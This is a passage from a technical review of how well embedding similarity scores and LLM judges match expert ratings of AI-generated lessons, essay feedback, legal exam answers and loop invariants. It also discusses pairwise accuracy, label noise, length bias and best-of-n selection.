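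Molavi and colleagues take the win over YouTube as evidence that the best models are effective, but the comparison favours the embedding models. YouTube had only the topic's title, while each embedding model had the full transcript of a video that experts had already accepted. YouTube also chose which 20 videos to show, but its score of 0.59 measures only how well it ordered them. A fairer test would rank the videos by their similarity to the title alone. The difference between that result and 0.79 would show how much the accepted example contributes.

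YouTube's order also looks better at the top of the list. Its top three contained an average of 1.7 accepted videos, compared with 2.0 for Voyage. Three of the embedding models beat YouTube on pairwise accuracy but not on precision in the top three, presumably because more of their correct pairs came from lower down, where few teachers look. Precision also depends on how many accepted videos a topic has. If there are only two besides the reference, no ranking can have a precision above 0.40 in the top five. The paper doesn't give the number of accepted videos, though Molavi and colleagues have released the labels.

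The experts judged videos, but the program read only transcripts. In a video on Python, the presenter may type a loop on screen and say only "so we write it like this". Dong and colleagues had an LLM score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, and its correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.84 to 0.23 when it had only the transcript. This drop overstates the problem here, because some of the criteria were about visual design, and the researcher who set the reference scores had read the comments the LLM wrote when it also had the visuals. On factual accuracy and topic coverage, the two criteria closest to those of Molavi and colleagues, the average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.67 to 0.94. Some of the disagreement between Voyage and the experts may therefore come from information missing from the transcripts, which a better embedding model could not recover.

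### The generated-lesson test

The second test used 22 of the topics, ten in Python and twelve in machine learning. The same experts supplied the intended outcomes for each topic. Molavi and colleagues asked six models to write lessons on these topics: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2 Flash from Google.

Each of the six models wrote two lessons on each of 22 topics, for a total of 264. One was brief, for learners who prefer little detail. The other was for people with cognitive impairments and had step-by-step explanations, short sentences and practical examples. A specialist in cognitive accessibility helped to design these features. The two experts discussed each lesson and accepted it only if both found it useful and suitable, which left 125, or 47%. Voyage ranked each set of six lessons by similarity to one accepted video.

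| Kind of lesson | Subject | Lessons | Accepted | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Python | 60 | 27 | 0.85 |
| Brief | Machine learning | 72 | 32 | 0.80 |
| For cognitive impairments | Python | 60 | 27 | 0.80 |
| For cognitive impairments | Machine learning | 72 | 39 | 0.83 |

Molavi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.83, but the four figures in the table average 0.82, whether weighted equally or by number of topics. The most likely explanation is that some sets of lessons were excluded. If all six lessons in a set got the same label, the set has no accepted–rejected pairs, so its accuracy can't be calculated. Averaging over the remaining sets, or over all the pairs, would weight the four figures slightly differently.

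The missing sets matter more than the trivial gap of 0.01. If every lesson had the same 47% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, one or two of the 44 sets would contain only one kind of label. The true number is probably higher, because some topics are harder than others for all six models. A teacher also most needs a warning when all six lessons in a set are bad.

A set of six also gives at most nine pairs, while a topic with 20 videos can give up to 90 for each reference. Three As and three Rs can appear in 20 orders, and four of these score at least 7 of 9, so a random ranking would do that well one time in five. But most of this luck averages out over 44 sets. Random rankings would rarely average more than 0.6, so Voyage's result is clearly better than chance.

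Because the sets are small, the average of 0.82 over 44 sets has a margin of error of about ±0.06. This estimate uses a standard approximation for the area under the ROC curve, with three accepted lessons in every set. The margin for a single row of the table is roughly twice as wide. Both margins are probably wider still, because the two sets on each topic share experts and outcomes. The figures therefore can't show that the score works better on generated lessons than on videos, or better on brief Python lessons than on the accessible ones.

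The figures also do not show how much the accuracy depends on the single reference chosen at random for each topic. All six lessons had the same intended outcomes, so their scores may have been close, and a different reference could have changed their order. Repeating the ranking with each accepted video in turn as the reference would show how much the accuracy varies, and would need no new expert labels.

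### How reliable the labels are

Molavi and colleagues don't report how often the two experts agreed before they discussed a lesson, or how they settled disagreements about the videos. The consensus gives each lesson one label, so readers can't tell how many decisions were close. Voyage's 0.79 is about as good as a second teacher if two experienced teachers working separately would rank only 80% of pairs the same way, but much worse if they would agree on 98%.

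Experts often disagree about teaching materials, at least at first. Dong and colleagues had 12 people with teaching experience rate the same 12 videos, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), two trained researchers used published reviews of science units to score 29 individual lessons. They gave the same score 61% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.23. They met twice to settle disagreements and agree on rules, then rescored the lessons and gave the same score 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.72. Some of that improvement could have come from remembering the lessons, but kappa was 0.86 on 24 lessons they both scored later. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two coders who had trained together on a detailed marking scheme also reached 0.72 on generated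 lessons. Experts can therefore reach good agreement on such material, but usually after training, and Molavi and colleagues don't describe any.

Random mistakes in the labels make a scorer look worse than it is. Suppose half the lessons deserve acceptance, and the experts mislabel a share *e* of both the good and the bad ones at random. A scorer whose true pairwise accuracy is *p* will then appear to have an accuracy of

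*p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect scorer would measure only 0.90, and a measured accuracy of 0.82 would mean a true accuracy of 0.90. Voyage could therefore be better than the results suggest.

Mistakes that the experts and the scorer share, by contrast, inflate the measured agreement. A video on cell division in Dong and colleagues' study placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one noted that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An embedding would probably miss the error too. If Molavi and colleagues' experts overlooked a similar error in a fluent lesson, a high similarity score for that lesson would count as a success. Their experts were less likely to do so because they had years of experience in the subject, but nobody checked their labels independently.

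### Length and other simple explanations

Molavi and colleagues don't report how well ranking lessons by word count, which requires no embedding model, would have done. It might have done well on the brief lessons, because the shortest lessons are probably the most likely to omit an outcome, and an omission was grounds for rejection. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways for people to grade generated text, found that length was closely associated with quality in its own material, where the researchers had set the level of quality in advance.

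Embedding similarity can also increase with length. Liu and Shu tested the middle-sized BGE model, whose small and large versions are in the video benchmark. Longer Reddit comments had embeddings closer to the average direction of all the comments, with a correlation of 0.60 between closeness and log length. If the same happens with lessons, longer ones would tend to score higher against any typical reference. Voyage may behave differently, as MPNet did.

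The researchers could settle much of this with their existing data by ranking the lessons by word count alone. The embedding would be adding little if that ranking also scored about 0.80, whereas length could not explain the result if it scored 0.55. But a high score for word count wouldn't prove that the similarity score is spurious. *JudgmentBench* also rewrote some texts to reverse the difference in length within a pair, and it cautions that even this cannot separate a bias towards length from real quality, because longer texts may contain more useful analysis. It would be better to compute Voyage's accuracy only on pairs of lessons with similar word counts.

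Another possible shortcut is to rank lessons by which model wrote them. The six models differ in ability, so always putting GPT-4o above GPT-3.5 might agree with the experts on many pairs. Each model also has a typical style, so a similarity score could sort the lessons by model without responding much to what each lesson covers. Molavi and colleagues report that every model produced both accepted and rejected lessons, so ranking by model can't match the experts perfectly, but they don't give each model's acceptance rate.

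### An LLM judge as the alternative

Molavi and colleagues chose embeddings because they are cheap to run, but they didn't test an LLM judge on the same lessons, so it is unknown how much accuracy they gave up. The test would have been inexpensive, going by the costs in *FLOWSTEP*.

*Automatic Classification of Pedagogical Materials against CS Curriculum Guidelines* (Saule, Subramanian and Bunescu, 2026) compares automatic methods with instructors' choices on a related task. Instructors had assigned topics and learning outcomes to 170 documents from computer science courses, and each method could return 20 suggestions per document from a list of about 2,800. Methods based on word embeddings recovered 14–21% of the instructors' choices, while the best LLM method recovered 48%.

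The comparison is probably biased towards the LLM, because the embeddings were of an old type that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. The result also depended heavily on the prompt. When asked for a plain yes or no on each topic, the LLM recovered only 19%, less than the best embedding method, because it answered yes to hundreds of topics. Asking for a score from 0 to 5 raised this to 29%, and scoring five topics at a time raised it to 42%. The embedding methods took about an hour on a laptop, while the best LLM method took four hours on a server with four graphics processors.

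Even the best LLM method found none of the instructors' choices for 33 documents. In about 20 of these, the instructor had labelled the document by its role in the course rather than by its content. One lecture on linked lists belonged to a data structures course, but most of its text was about writing classes and function calls in Java. Embedding the text would probably lead to the same mistake. This is a weakness of using a transcript in place of stated outcomes, since most of the text may not be about what the teacher meant to teach.

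Studies that asked LLMs to grade whole lessons give mixed results. Li and colleagues had small models score science lessons averaging about 5,900 words. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models that wrote lessons for Molavi and colleagues, reached a weighted kappa of 0.04 with the human scores. The best small model reached 0.16, and 0.26 after further training on human-scored lessons. An embedding ranking with an accuracy of about 0.8 might well beat these models, although the lessons in the two studies are very different.

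Larger models look better, but their tests were less demanding. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two experts whether they agreed with the scores that three LLMs gave to 12 science units. The experts agreed with 87% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, 84% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude Sonnet 4's. All 12 units came from programmes already known for their quality, and Gemini gave them an average of 2.96 out of 3. A judge that gave every unit full marks would have done about as well, so the result doesn't show that Gemini can recognise a bad unit. Dong and colleagues gave their judge, built on the newer Gemini 3 Flash, a harder test. Its scores differed from the experts' consensus by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.87 for the median expert. A current LLM judge with a good prompt could therefore plausibly match or beat Voyage on these lessons,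 particularly on factual errors.

The embedding and lesson-writing models in the two tests all date from 2025 or earlier, and both kinds have improved since. Newer embedding models may rank the same 264 lessons more accurately. But newer lesson-writing models probably omit fewer outcomes and make fewer errors, so experts would accept more of their lessons. The remaining bad lessons would then be harder to tell from the good ones, and more sets would have no rejected lesson. Pairwise accuracy could therefore rise or fall with current models.

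## Agreement with experts on other kinds of text

Researchers in other fields have compared similarity scores with verdicts on essay feedback, legal answers and statements about computer programs. They usually report correlations, whereas Molavi and colleagues report pairwise accuracy, so it helps to put the results on a common scale. Suppose experts accept the better half of the texts, and the scores and the quality of the texts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

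pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

Correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to pairwise accuracies of 0.64, 0.73 and 0.88. The accuracies of 0.79 on videos and 0.83 on generated lessons correspond to correlations of about 0.62 and 0.70. The conversion is rough because most of the correlations below pool texts written for different requests. Pooling usually lowers a correlation if the scorer's scale shifts from one request to the next.

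### Comments on student essays

In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models make the same comments on college essays as the students' instructors did. They needed a scorer that could detect when two comments make the same point, so two graduate students rated 120 pairs of comments from 0 to 4. Under the rating guidelines, "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" score 4, although they have no words in common. "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" score 0 because they contradict each other. The two students' ratings correlated at 0.76. The table shows how well various scorers matched the average of their ratings.

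| Scorer | Correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, chrF) | below 0.1 |
| Small embedding models (MiniLM, MPNet) and BERTScore | below 0.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.60 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large, with a prefix | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.81 |

OpenAI's embedding model reached 0.67 only when the researchers put the phrase "Semantic content of instructor feedback on a student-written paragraph" before each comment. Its results depended heavily on this kind of context. The 0.67 is the best result on the same 120 pairs, so it may be slightly too high for new comments. A teacher without rated pairs also could not find out which phrase works.

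The best LLMs do about as well as another annotator would. They correlate more strongly with the students' average rating than the students do with each other (0.76), but an average of two ratings contains less noise than either one. If a third person agreed with each student at 0.76, that person's correlation with the average would be 0.76/√((1 + 0.76)/2), or about 0.81. The best embedding model does worse than this third person would, but better than the smallest LLM.

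The students rated how similar two comments were, which is close to what embedding models are trained to measure. They didn't rate how good either comment was. Even a scorer that matched their ratings perfectly would give a low score to a helpful comment that the instructor didn't make.

The researchers then used the best LLM scorer in a method called UniMatch, which compares two sets of comments point by point. An LLM first splits each set into single points. The scorer rates every pairing of an instructor's point with a model's point. An algorithm then matches the points one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Since 4 is the highest rating,

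precision = total similarity / (4 × number of the model's points)

recall = total similarity / (4 × number of the instructor's points)

If an instructor makes two points about a paragraph, a model makes four, and the best matches are rated 4 and 2, the ratings total 6. Precision is then 6/16, or 0.38, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75. The method combines them into F1 using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.50. Missing points lower recall and superfluous ones lower precision, whereas a single cosine between the two whole texts would mix these effects.

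F1 never exceeded 0.4 in 74 combinations of models and prompts. GPT-5.1 scored 0.32 when prompted for the single most important comment and 0.14 when allowed any number of comments. The models may be commenting on the wrong things. The scores may also be low because an instructor writes only a few of the many reasonable comments on a paragraph. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues don't report what a second instructor would score against the first, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

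The whole method was also checked against an expert's judgement. For each of 20 paragraphs, a writing expert ranked three sets of generated comments, with F1 scores close to 0, 0.5 and 1. The ranking correlated with F1 at 0.84. This was an easy test, because the three scores were so far apart, and the expert judged quality by comparing the generated comments with the instructor's.

### Answers to German law exams

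Law exams provide a more direct test, because graders mark the quality of each answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 15 exam-style cases in German law and selected three per case for human grading: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by an LLM. Three reviewers graded each answer out of 100 without knowing who had written it, using a rubric and an expert's model answer.

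The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 24 points apart on average. The reliability of a single reviewer's grade (intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.63, and the reliability of three reviewers' average grade was 0.84. Such disagreement is normal for the field. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

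The table gives each scorer's correlation with the reviewers' average grade, with the number of answers in brackets. Every scorer compares an answer with the expert's model answer.

| Scorer | People's answers, with or without AI | LLM answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.70 (30) | 0.70 (15) | 0.70 (45) |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.67 (30) | 0.68 (15) | 0.68 (45) |
| METEOR (word overlap) | 0.71 (30) | 0.78 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
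| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 0.53 (7) | −0.01 (15) | 0.32 (22) |
| BERTScore | not available | 0.59 (15) | not available |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7) | 0.85 (15) | 0.85 (22) |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 (30) | 0.64 (15) | not reported |

Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, the scorer closest to Molavi and colleagues' method, did worst. Its overall correlation of 0.32 covers only 22 answers, while the figures for word overlap cover 45. But on the 15 LLM answers that all the scorers graded, its correlation was −0.01, and the gap between it and word overlap was even wider. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be moderate.

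Larger samples show the same pattern, although their grades come from the LLM judge rather than from humans. On 180 LLM answers to the same cases, the correlation with the judge's grades was 0.28 for sentence embeddings and 0.69 for ROUGE. On nearly 7,000 LLM answers to published exam cases, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.52.

These results provide little evidence about how well the scorers rank several answers to one request. Each of the 15 LLM answers that people graded was about a different case, and the scorers compared it with a different model answer. A scorer could do well only if its scores were comparable across cases, which a fixed cut-off also requires. The larger samples contain several answers to each case, but their correlations also pool the cases. Sentence embeddings might do better when comparing answers to the same case.

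MoverScore also uses embeddings, but it did best of all. It keeps a separate embedding for each word and measures how far the words of one text would have to move to match those of the other. Embeddings can therefore contain the relevant information about a legal answer, but a model may lose much of it when it compresses the whole answer into one list of numbers.

Truncation could also explain part of the poor result. Many sentence-embedding models process at most 512 tokens, and some only 128. The LLMs' answers averaged from about 700 to 2,400 words, depending on the LLM. With such a limit, the similarity score would reflect little more than the openings, where a German exam answer typically states which claim it will examine. Molavi and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting long texts into segments.

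Nagl and colleagues attribute the success of word overlap to the fixed form of these answers. Students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. They also cite each provision by its number, so an answer that applies the right law contains some of the same citations as the model answer, word for word. An embedding, by contrast, might treat two neighbouring provisions as nearly the same.

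Answer length also contributes to the correlations between word overlap and grades. Among the LLMs whose answers people graded, Llama 4 and Qwen3-235B wrote the shortest answers and got the lowest grades, and a short answer has fewer chances to share words with a long one. Controlling for length weakened the correlations but didn't remove them. The sentence embeddings barely reflected the difference in quality. Llama 4's answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.776 with the model answers, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.766, even though the LLM judge gave Llama 4's answers 38 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 56.

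The LLM judge's correlation of 0.76 on people's answers is about what one more reviewer would achieve. On LLM answers, the judge's correlation was 0.64, while another reviewer's grades would correlate with the average of the three at roughly 0.77, by the same reasoning as for the essay comments. Nagl and colleagues also formally tested whether the judge could replace each of the five reviewers. It could replace three of them on people's answers and none on LLM answers. The five other LLM judges they tried also did worse on LLM answers. Five reviewers and 15 answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a screening program grades only LLM text, so a judge's agreement with experts on human writing may overstate how well it agrees with them on the text being screened.

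LLM judges can also differ in how strictly they score. The other five judges ranked the 12 LLM systems almost exactly as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But at the same cut-off of 50 points, the share of answers that passed ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the judge. The cut-off therefore still has to be set with labelled examples when an LLM judge replaces an embedding model.

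Similarity scores were much better for comparing systems than for comparing individual answers. On the published exam cases, BERTScore's correlation with the judge was only 0.37 for single answers. When Nagl and colleagues averaged each system's scores over about 580 cases, BERTScore ranked the 12 systems almost as the judge did (correlation 0.97). Averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores. A platform could therefore use a similarity score to choose which model should write its lessons, even if the score is too noisy for choosing between two lessons.

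### Explanations of Romanian laws

Similarity did even worse in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026). Six LLMs read 15 Romanian legislative proposals and tried to reproduce the official memorandum explaining the reasons for each one. Each model tried five times per proposal, for 450 texts in total. An LLM judge rated how close each text came to the official memorandum, from 1 to 5. The cosine similarity between the two texts had a correlation of −0.04 with this rating, compared with 0.42 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words.

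No person graded these texts, so the result shows only that two automatic scorers disagree. The judge also has weaknesses, since it never gave a rating below 3 and its ratings correlated with text length at 0.56. Longer texts can also share more words with a long memorandum, so length may explain some of ROUGE-1's apparent success.

The embedding model was also a serious handicap for the cosine. Lucau and Voicu used a small multilingual version of MiniLM, which by default reads only the first 128 tokens of a text, while the official memoranda ran from about 2,000 to 35,000 characters. Unless the researchers split the texts first, the cosine scores reflected only the opening lines. The result is therefore weak evidence about similarity scoring in general, though it is a good reason to check an embedding model's input limit.

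### Training on right and wrong answers

The embedding models in these studies were not trained on the task. A developer with labelled examples can train a scorer to respond to the differences that matter. An early test of this approach comes from program verification, where software can check every answer, so the labels contain no human disagreement.

To prove that a program with a loop works, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Together with the fact that the loop has ended, the invariant must also imply the result the programmer wants to prove. Suppose *i*, *a* and *b* start at 0, and *n* is not negative. While *i* is less than *n*, each pass adds 1 to *i* and adds either 1 to *a* and 2 to *b*, or 2 to *a* and 1 to *b*. The programmer wants to prove that *a* + *b* = 3*n* when the loop ends.

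A correct invariant is "*i* ≤ *n* and *a* + *b* = 3*i*". Every pass adds 3 to *a* + *b* and 1 to *i*, so the equation stays true. The loop ends only when *i* is at least *n*. Since *i* is also at most *n*, it equals *n*, and so *a* + *b* = 3*n*. The almost identical statement "*a* + *b* = 3*i*" is also true throughout, but it is too weak for this proof because it doesn't rule out *i* being greater than *n*.

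Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 propose invariants until one passed the verifier or ten minutes ran out. They then tested whether similarity to the problem statement could move a correct invariant up the list. Their training method, iRank, is a form of contrastive training with these steps:

1. Collect problems, each with some invariants that the verifier accepted and some that it rejected.
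2. Turn each problem and each invariant into an embedding with an existing model, which stays unchanged throughout.
3. Pass both embeddings through a small neural network, which produces a new embedding for each.
4. Compute the cosine between the new embeddings of a problem and an invariant, ignoring any minus sign.
5. Compare the result with a target of 1 for a correct invariant or 0 for a wrong one, and square the difference.
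6. Adjust the network to reduce the average of these squares, and go through the data again, 20 times in all.

For example, suppose a correct invariant starts with a cosine of 0.80 and a wrong one with 0.82. The squared differences from their targets of 1 and 0 are 0.04 and 0.67, so training mainly lowers the wrong invariant's cosine. If training moves the two cosines to 0.90 and 0.30, the squared differences fall to 0.01 and 0.09, and the correct invariant now ranks first.

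Every wrong example is a hard negative, a failed answer to the same problem, so the network can't succeed by recognising the subject.

The researchers divided the problems into five groups and tested a network on each group after training it on the other four. The table gives results for the 250 problems that GPT-3.5 solved. Ada and Davinci are two older OpenAI embedding models.

| Ranking method | Median rank of the correct invariant | Correct invariant in first place |
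|---|---|---|
| Random order | 31 | 8% |
| Ada, without training | 31.5 | 11% |
| Davinci, without training | 32 | 10% |
| Word similarity (TF-IDF) | 24 | 18% |
| Ada, with iRank | 5 | 28% |
| Davinci, with iRank | 4 | 29% |

Without training, neither embedding model differed significantly from random order. The same Ada model reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.68 in Molavi and colleagues' video benchmark, so a model can be useful for one kind of text and nearly useless for another. The comparison isn't exact, because Chakraborty and colleagues compared candidates with the problem rather than with an approved answer. Comparing them with a known correct invariant might have worked better, but the ranking is unnecessary once a correct invariant is known.

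With iRank, the verifier had to check far fewer candidates, but this didn't always save time. Checking in random order took an average of 3.7 seconds per problem. With iRank, the whole process took 3.0 seconds using Ada but 10.9 using the larger Davinci, because computing the embeddings took longer than the checks it avoided. Ranking would save much more time for lessons, since an expert has to read each one to check it. The obstacle would be getting labels, because a verifier can label thousands of invariants in an afternoon, whereas Molavi and colleagues' experts had to discuss all 264 lessons.

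### Calibrating an LLM on expert labels

Expert labels can improve an LLM reviewer too. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on AI tutors' feedback that experts had scored on 16 dimensions. The training examples contained the scores but no reasons for them. The fine-tuned model matched the experts' scores 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. Prompting alone, with or without examples, produced limited agreement with the experts on content quality.

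The 79.8% is the share of individual scores that match, whereas the 0.79 for videos is a pairwise accuracy. Judging by the kappa, chance alone would produce about 36% matching scores, compared with 50% for pairwise accuracy. The feedback was on synthetic student work in computer science, based on real coursework, so agreement on real students' work could differ.

Qian and colleagues also found that the experts tended to judge feedback as a whole, while the LLM scored the 16 dimensions more independently. If experts judge lessons the same way, a single number could reflect more of their judgement than one would expect from the length of a rubric, but a teacher couldn't use it to work out what to fix.

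### Test questions and curriculum standards

Matching test questions to curriculum standards is similar to checking whether a lesson fits its intended outcomes. Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, started with 3,011 mathematics and reading questions for American pupils from kindergarten to grade 5. Experts had matched each question to the skill it tests. The researchers paired each question with three wrong skills: one from the other subject, one from a different area of the same subject, and one from the same area.

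A mismatch between a question and the skill assigned to it can be hard to spot. For example, one question asks which fraction a point on a number line represents. The correct skill is locating fractions on a number line, and the closest wrong skill is expressing whole numbers as fractions. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues cite studies in which earlier embedding-based methods caught clear mismatches but often did poorly on subtle ones.

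GPT-4o-mini judged each pair with no examples in its prompt. Its F1 for finding mismatches ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on grade and subject. These scores are less impressive than they look, because three-quarters of the pairs were mismatches. A program that called every pair a mismatch would have an F1 of 0.86 while wrongly rejecting every correct pair. In kindergarten, where GPT-4o-mini's F1 was only 0.85 to 0.86, it accepted 90–95% of the correct pairs, so it clearly used information in the text. But it caught only about 77% of the mismatches, and a reviewer who relied on it would miss the rest.

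When the LLM had to choose the right skill from the full list for a grade and subject, it did well in mathematics but worse in reading, where the skills overlap more in meaning. The researchers then used sentence embeddings to shorten the list before the LLM chose. This improved the results substantially, and the correct skill was among the top five suggestions more than 95% of the time. Embeddings can thus help discard clearly wrong options with little computation, even when they can't make the final choice. A platform could similarly use embedding similarity to discard lessons that miss the topic, then have an LLM or a teacher compare the rest.

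### When similarity is informative

Similarity to a reference can measure quality only if a good text must have roughly the same content as the reference. A test question has one correct skill, and a legal case has a limited number of defensible solutions. An essay paragraph allows many good comments, so a low similarity to the instructor's comments may mean only that the model commented on something else. The Romanian proposals varied in how much they constrained the content of a good memorandum. The LLM judge gave the generated memoranda an average of 4.53 when a law implemented an EU directive or changed a procedure, where the reasons follow a familiar template. The average was 3.93 when a proposal reserved money for a particular religious institution, where the reasons depend on local politics.

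The units also need to be short enough for an embedding to represent their content. Word overlap tracks the grades of legal answers because their content is fairly predictable, but a single embedding of the whole answer loses most of this information. A one-sentence skill statement contains much less information, so its embedding has less to leave out.

Finally, the candidates have to differ in what they cover. Loop invariants are short and the verifier's standard is strict, but all the candidates for a problem use the same few variables and differ in a condition or a multiplier. Untrained embeddings ranked them no better than chance. These studies used different embedding models, languages and labels, so they can't show how much each requirement matters.

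Generated lessons meet two of the conditions fairly well. Their intended outcomes fix most of the content, and weak lessons probably often leave some of it out. The lessons are long, though a developer could reduce this problem by scoring each outcome separately, much as UniMatch scores each comment. The teacher would first have to write down the outcomes. The program would then score the segment of the lesson that best matches each outcome and report the lowest score. In the earlier example, where the two kinds of loop had a cosine of 0.6, the lesson on `for` loops alone scored 0.89 as a whole, but it would score only 0.6 for the `while` outcome.

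## What happens when the score selects

Best-of-*n* selection means generating *n* texts, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, for one request *x* and keeping the one to which the scorer *r* gives the highest score, *r*(*x*, *y*), in the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A teacher who ranks six lessons by similarity and uses only the first is doing best-of-six selection. The other five scores affect the choice only by being lower. A scorer's average agreement with experts, which counts every text equally, can therefore be a poor guide to how well the scorer selects.

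### Agreement overall and within a request

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an LLM judge on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each request had four responses from Llama models, and each response had a reference quality score. GPT-5 graded the responses from 0 to 100. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 within a request (after subtracting each request's average from both sets of scores).

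The gap arises because some requests get better responses than others from every model. Differences between requests made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades. A judge can match these differences without knowing which of the four responses to a request is best. Given these shares, agreement within requests contributes only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

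Landesberg measures the usefulness of a judge by its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that it achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

In one of Landesberg's examples, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that always finds the best response has a recovery of 100%, and one that gives all four the same grade has a recovery of 0%. A judge that picks the second-best response has a recovery of −27%, because 0.70 is below the random average. GPT-5's recovery on the 5,000 requests was 21%. It picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for a random pick.

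If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution within each request, recovery equals the within-request correlation, however many candidates there are. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 requests roughly follow this rule. The weakest judge, Llama 3.3, had a within-request correlation of 0.23 and a recovery of 19%, while the strongest, GPT-5.2, had 0.70 and 69%.

Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because pairwise accuracy only compares lessons on the same topic. Their accuracy of 0.83 on generated lessons corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70, so by the same rule, picking the top-scoring lesson would achieve about 70% of the possible improvement in expert-judged quality.

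But their task may have been easier than Landesberg's. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each request, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the similar responses apart. The six models that wrote the lessons differ in ability, so some of the pairs of accepted and rejected lessons were probably easy too. A teacher who asks one good model for six drafts has to choose between more similar lessons. In a pilot with four responses from a single model, the judge's recovery was 2%, but the pilot covered only 24 requests.

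### Ties

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, so two responses to the same request got the same grade 67% of the time. For nearly every request, at least two responses shared the top grade, so the program chose between them at random. When GPT-5 graded one response higher than another, it agreed with the reference scores 68% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip lowers this to 55%.

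Landesberg then gave GPT-5 two responses at a time and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 had graded the two responses equally in 3,662 pairs where their reference scores differed. When it compared the responses in these pairs directly, it nearly always chose one, and 79% of its choices were right. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these responses apart, but its separate grades were too coarse to show the difference.

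Pairwise judging doesn't always help. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare all six pairs among four responses, its recovery was 12%, compared with 26% when it graded each response separately. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons in a pilot of 40 requests. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a teacher with six lessons, and so 15 pairs, shouldn't assume that comparing them is worth the extra tokens.

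A finer grading scale can also reduce ties. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts graded all 464 from 0 to 7. Always choosing the best of the 16 would give an average grade of 4.62. When o3 judged the proofs only as correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48. When it graded each proof from 0 to 7 five times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the researchers took the median grade, its picks averaged 4.14. These picks also beat those from tournaments in which o3 compared proofs two at a time.

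Cosine similarity has many decimal places, so two different lessons almost never tie. This is an advantage over a judge with 20 grades, but only if the small differences reflect quality. If two lessons score 0.871 and 0.869 because one has a longer greeting, choosing the higher score is no better than choosing at random.

### How often the top lesson would be acceptable

Molavi Hajiagha and colleagues report how many pairs the ranking got right, but not how often experts had accepted the top generated lesson. The second figure can be estimated from the first with some assumptions. Suppose that three of the six lessons are acceptable. Suppose also that the scores are independent, that each group's scores follow a normal distribution, and that both distributions have the same standard deviation. The calculation then has three steps:

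1. Set the average score of the unacceptable lessons to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and let *d* be the average score of the acceptable ones. The difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable lesson's score then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2.
2. Pairwise accuracy is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For an accuracy of 0.83, *d* is 1.35.
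3. The top lesson is acceptable if the highest of the three acceptable scores beats all three unacceptable ones. With φ as the density of the standard normal distribution, the chance of this is

∫ 3 φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x* − *d*)² Φ(*x*)³ d*x* ≈ 0.90

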